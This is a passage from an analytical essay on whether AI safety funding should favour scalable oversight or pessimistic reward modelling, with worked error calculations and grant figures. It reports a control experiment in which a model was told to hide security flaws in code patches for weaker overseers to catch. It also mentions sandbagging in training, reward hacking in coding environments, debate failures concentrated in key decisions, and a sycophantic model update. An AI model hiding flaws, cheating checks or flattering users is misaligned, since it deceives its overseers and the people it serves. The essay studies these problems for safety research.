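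### Careful labels are scarce

Improving the evaluators can also make estimation error worse, because careful judgments are expensive and developers can afford fewer of them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's research plan, gives the example of an AI-written legal contract several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check it, but a second AI system could point to a suspicious clause, leaving them only a few lines to read. Even so, the plan predicts that such oversight will remain too expensive to apply to every action a powerful model takes in training, and even more so after release.

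They therefore expect developers to use cheaper AI judges for most of the work. A judge trained on a few careful labels has to score many responses that no careful evaluator has seen. Its errors on those responses are largely estimation error, even if all its training labels were correct.

The number of labels needed depends on their use. The Google DeepMind plan cites a 2023 study by Zhou and colleagues that got strong results from teaching a model to follow instructions by imitating only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. But the reward models of Gao and colleagues did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

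The earlier formula shows how better statistics could make careful labels worth buying. Suppose the budget covers either a million ordinary comparisons or 40,000 careful ones, which each cost 25 times as much and halve the floor. Suppose also that a more efficient method gets as much from one comparison as standard training gets from four.

| Labels | Standard training | More efficient method |
|---|---|---|
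| 1,000,000 ordinary | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| 40,000 careful | 0.075 | 0.05 |

Careful labels increase the total error under standard training because there are too few of them, but they give the lowest error in the table under the more efficient method. Switching to that method raises the highest price worth paying for a careful label from about 12 times the ordinary price to 36 times.

The fourfold improvement is an assumption, and pessimism may not provide it. Most pessimistic methods avoid responses with uncertain scores instead of making the scores more accurate. In the summarization experiment by Xu and colleagues, they added little to a standard KL penalty. Choosing which responses to label may save more money than choosing how to penalize unlabeled ones.

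The same problem appears in an approach that avoids difficult judgments. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* includes easy-to-hard generalization, in which developers train a model only on tasks easy enough to label reliably and hope that what it learns carries over to harder ones. This keeps evaluator error out of the labels, but the hard tasks have no labels, so success depends on how the model generalizes beyond its data.

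### Combining caution with oversight

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, combine the two approaches in one procedure for AI agents. At each step, the agent proposes several actions, including a safe default such as doing nothing. A group of overseers, which can be weaker AI models, scores each action. The procedure then takes the action a with the highest value of

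U(a) − λ × sum over overseers of |q(a) − q(default)|

Here U is the agent's own score for the action, q is an overseer's score, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. The penalty grows as the overseers' scores for an action rise above or fall below their scores for the default. The overseers don't have to agree on what the agent should do.

Observed harm determines how cautious the procedure is. After each action,

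new λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

where the loss is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it was not, α is the rate of harm the developer will accept, and η is the size of the adjustment. With α = 5 percent and η = 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It therefore takes 19 harmless actions to undo the effect of one harmful action.

Overman and Bayati prove that over T steps the average loss exceeds α by at most

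((λ_safe − λ_start)/η + 1) / T

where λ_safe is a level of caution at which the agent always takes the default. If λ_safe is 3, λ starts at zero and η is 0.3, this is 11/T, or about 3.7 percentage points after 300 steps. The result holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent meets. It assumes that the default is harmless, that the procedure learns the true loss after each action, and that at least one overseer scores every other action differently from the default.

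The procedure was tested on 300 real software issues. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, wrote a minimal, a medium and a thorough patch for each issue. Half the time, it was instructed to hide a security flaw in the thorough patch. Ten instances of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch alongside four randomly chosen files from the same project. The minimal patch was the default.

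The last column of the table, calculated from the published results, shows what a developer could achieve by ignoring the overseers. It assumes the developer chooses randomly between the minimal and thorough patches, picking the thorough one just often enough to produce the same rate of planted flaws.

| Selection rule | Chosen patches with a planted flaw | Issues solved | Solved by random choice |
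|---|---|---|---|
| Always minimal | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The procedure kept the rate of flaws close to or below each target, as the theorem predicts. But at the three targets shown, it solved only about one to four more issues out of 300 than random choice would have. Most of the protection came from learning which earlier patches were harmful and returning to the minimal patch, so the test is weak evidence that these overseers could recognize hidden flaws. However, to use random choice, the developer would need to know the rate of flaws in advance.

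The overseers seem to have helped more in a text-based adventure game, where the procedure limited ethical violations. With a target of 15 percent, the violation rate was 12.7 percent, compared with 21.5 percent for the unconstrained agent. The average reward was about the same (55.5 and 54.0). Mixing the safest and unconstrained agents at random would give a reward of about 46 at that violation rate. Rewards varied considerably between the ten runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

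The recorded losses can still contain evaluator error. Overman and Bayati knew which patches contained planted flaws, but outside an experiment the procedure would count unnoticed harm as success. If evaluators notice only half the harmful actions, a recorded rate of 5 percent means a true rate of 10 percent. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that reliable verdicts may be rare, or that the judge may be fallible. They also consider the method poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls a long-run average and becomes more cautious only after harm.

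The method is also vulnerable to shared error. Suppose the agent values a harmful action 1 point more than the default. If the overseers' scores for the two actions differ by 0.5 in total, λ = 2 is enough to block the harmful one. If they differ by only 0.05, λ has to reach 20, and the agent would then reject many useful actions too.

Developers can also use uncertainty to direct expert attention to cases where they have little data. In the Google DeepMind plan, a monitor that uses few resources checks a model's outputs and passes the most suspicious or unclear ones to a monitor that uses more. Anthropic suggests using an anomaly detector to flag unusual inputs, which people could then label to improve a monitor's coverage.

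Neither would reliably find responses like C, which raters have judged often and overrate with confidence. A developer could reserve part of the expert budget for randomly chosen responses. If 5 percent of responses are like C, experts should find about ten in 200 random checks. The rest of the budget could still go to the most uncertain responses.

### What published agendas favour

In its reward-modelling agenda, *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls for theories of both errors. It attributes "label error" to the limits of human judgment and separates it from "generalisation error" in the reward model. It also mentions a form of pessimism, but as a possible way to stop models from deliberately underperforming during training.

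Google DeepMind's plan for preventing misaligned behaviour gives oversight a larger role than uncertainty estimation. The plan is to improve oversight first, then train the model on the improved verdicts. Within oversight, the researchers intend to focus on debate. They explain that they are more hopeful about improving the training signal than about controlling how a model generalizes from a poor one. Uncertainty estimation helps developers choose training examples and decide when to use a more expensive monitor.

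Anthropic describes three difficulties in supervising advanced systems. Judgments become noisier on hard problems, and expert labels or experiments become too expensive to obtain in quantity. These two mainly produce estimation error. The third is that overseers make systematic errors, which is evaluator error. Anthropic considers systematic errors the most challenging when a model is capable enough to learn to exploit them.

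These documents support giving oversight priority, but they are weak evidence about how much it should get. Anthropic calls its recommendations a "tasting menu", not a comprehensive list. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, which introduces the institute's research agenda, says the agenda deliberately favours areas the safety community underrates. It also warns readers not to treat the large number of questions about debate as a sign of importance, since they partly reflect what AISI's teams and collaborators have worked on. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, has worked on both oversight and reward-model uncertainty. He helped propose debate in 2018 and co-wrote the 2022 study of uncertainty in reward models with Gleave.

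The available funding figures cover alignment research as a whole. UK AISI's grant programme, the Alignment Project, began in July 2025 with more than £15 million. The total had reached £27 million by February 20, 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. AISI invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60, an average of about £450,000 each if they received the full £27 million.

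At that average, the other 41 full proposals would have cost about £18 million. Some might be worth funding elsewhere, though reviewers may have rejected them for good reasons. The grants cover fields ranging from economics to the mathematics of optimization, so the total is a poor measure of spending on oversight or pessimism. AISI had planned another round for summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme that year as unlikely. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants.

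### A funder's next dollar

A funder would ideally compare how much harm each extra dollar prevents. That depends on how serious the problem is, whether research can reduce it, how much work it already receives, and whether a company would pay for the research anyway.

If the priority is preventing serious harm, there is a stronger case for oversight research on slow harms that leave no independent record, and for pessimism research on unprecedented actions that nobody can undo. Visible collapses in ordinary chatbot training matter less to a safety funder, because developers can usually prevent them with a KL penalty or by stopping training earlier.

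Pessimism is easier to study than oversight because researchers can prove theorems about it and run experiments on small models, but its gains over ordinary precautions have often been modest. Oversight research costs more. UK AISI observes that experiments often need very large models to show an effect, and that positive results beyond two-turn exchanges have been hard to get even with frontier models. Still, Kenton and colleagues' results with debate training suggest that the problem is tractable, at least in mathematics.

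Neglect is harder to compare without figures for spending on each topic. In a UK government press release, Irving called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". This supports more funding for the field, but not for one kind of alignment research over another.

If companies' incentives led them to fix only the failures that customers could see, a funder might leave those to them and pay for work on hidden ones. This argument is a reconstruction, but UK AISI makes a related conjecture about reward hacking in programming tasks. Developers repair the training environments in which they catch a model cheating, and AISI suspects that this leaves harder-to-catch cheats in place. OpenAI's withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o update as users complained also fits the argument.

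Clear evidence contradicts the simple version of the claim. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a Google DeepMind team for "amplified oversight", the company's term for scalable oversight. Anthropic and OpenAI both support the Alignment Project. Companies also have commercial reasons to find hidden errors. A customer who buys a contract several thousand pages long cannot check it, but will be unhappy if a court later finds a mistake.

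Companies probably have little commercial reason to look for harms that nobody will trace to their products, such as advice that slightly worsens many people's decisions. Even when a company cares about a problem, it may not fund the research. Anthropic, for example, says it lacks the capacity to invest in many of the research directions it recommends.

These considerations favour spending more of any additional funding on oversight than on pessimism, especially oversight of tasks without answer keys and harms without an independent record, but they don't justify abandoning pessimism research. Within that research, a funder could support methods for using scarce expert labels and handling unprecedented actions. These methods have less immediate commercial value than another penalty for ordinary preference models.

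### Choosing a research problem

A researcher also has to consider how much progress they could make on each problem. If progress on oversight is worth twice as much as progress on pessimism, a statistician who would advance three times faster on pessimism should still choose it. This may no longer hold if the statistician can apply the same skills to oversight.

UK AISI's *Learning Theory* contains several such problems. One is whether an oversight method can decline to judge unsafe questions and still guarantee a limited loss of usefulness. AISI suggests developing "selective debate", which would combine debate with the option to abstain. Abstaining leaves the question unanswered, and the training process also loses the information it would have gained from the model's answer.

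Another problem is the errors that remain when oversight succeeds on average. Some debate methods aim to ensure honesty in all but a small fraction of cases. If that fraction is one in 10,000, a million decisions will include about 100 failures. These may do little harm if they are scattered at random, but a policy that could control where they occur might concentrate them in the most important decisions. Limiting that control requires the kind of worst-case mathematics that pessimism researchers already use.

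Someone with a small computing budget could add evaluator error to a gold-reward experiment by making the labels wrong whenever a response has a particular feature, then measure how well each method performs despite the errors. UK AISI wants small-scale experiments for scalable oversight more generally, because they would let researchers test ideas faster.

Psychologists and human-computer interaction researchers could study how to present AI assistance without encouraging people to accept it uncritically. Staff at AI companies have access to production training runs, so they may be best placed to compare the learned reward, ordinary raters' verdicts and expert verdicts on the same optimized responses.

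### Findings that would change the split

The main premises of the argument for an oversight-heavy split come from Wen and colleagues, on the danger of errors that people cannot recognize, and Casper and colleagues, on the limits of RLHF. The step from these premises to a funding decision is partly a reconstruction, and it assumes that research on untraceable harms has few commercial backers. The argument would be weaker if the original raters rejected most of the bad responses that remain after ordinary precautions, because that would mean most of the remaining errors were estimation errors. It would also be weaker if debate stopped helping on tasks without short, checkable answers.

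The case for favouring pessimism is reconstructed here from technical results. Its defenders could say that pessimism works with existing labels, has proven guarantees, and limits some evaluator errors without having to detect them. They could add that company agendas already favour oversight, so extra funding might achieve more in a less popular field. To support this case, pessimistic methods would have to beat a well-tuned KL penalty repeatedly, with experts or answer keys judging quality. If they continued to match it on average, the case would depend mainly on preventing rare failures, and would need evidence that practical pessimistic methods do this.

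The case for a joint programme draws on Google DeepMind's expectation that good oversight will remain expensive and on Overman and Bayati's attempt to combine oversight with caution. The further claim that careful labels and pessimism are worth more together than separately is an inference from this work. Researchers could test it with four training runs of equal total cost. Two would use many ordinary labels, and two would use fewer, more careful ones. In each pair, one run would use standard training and the other a pessimistic method. Experts who had not supplied any of the labels would then grade the results. If pessimism helped more with careful labels than with ordinary ones, a funder would have a reason to support the two lines of work together. If it helped equally with both, the funder could judge each line of work separately.
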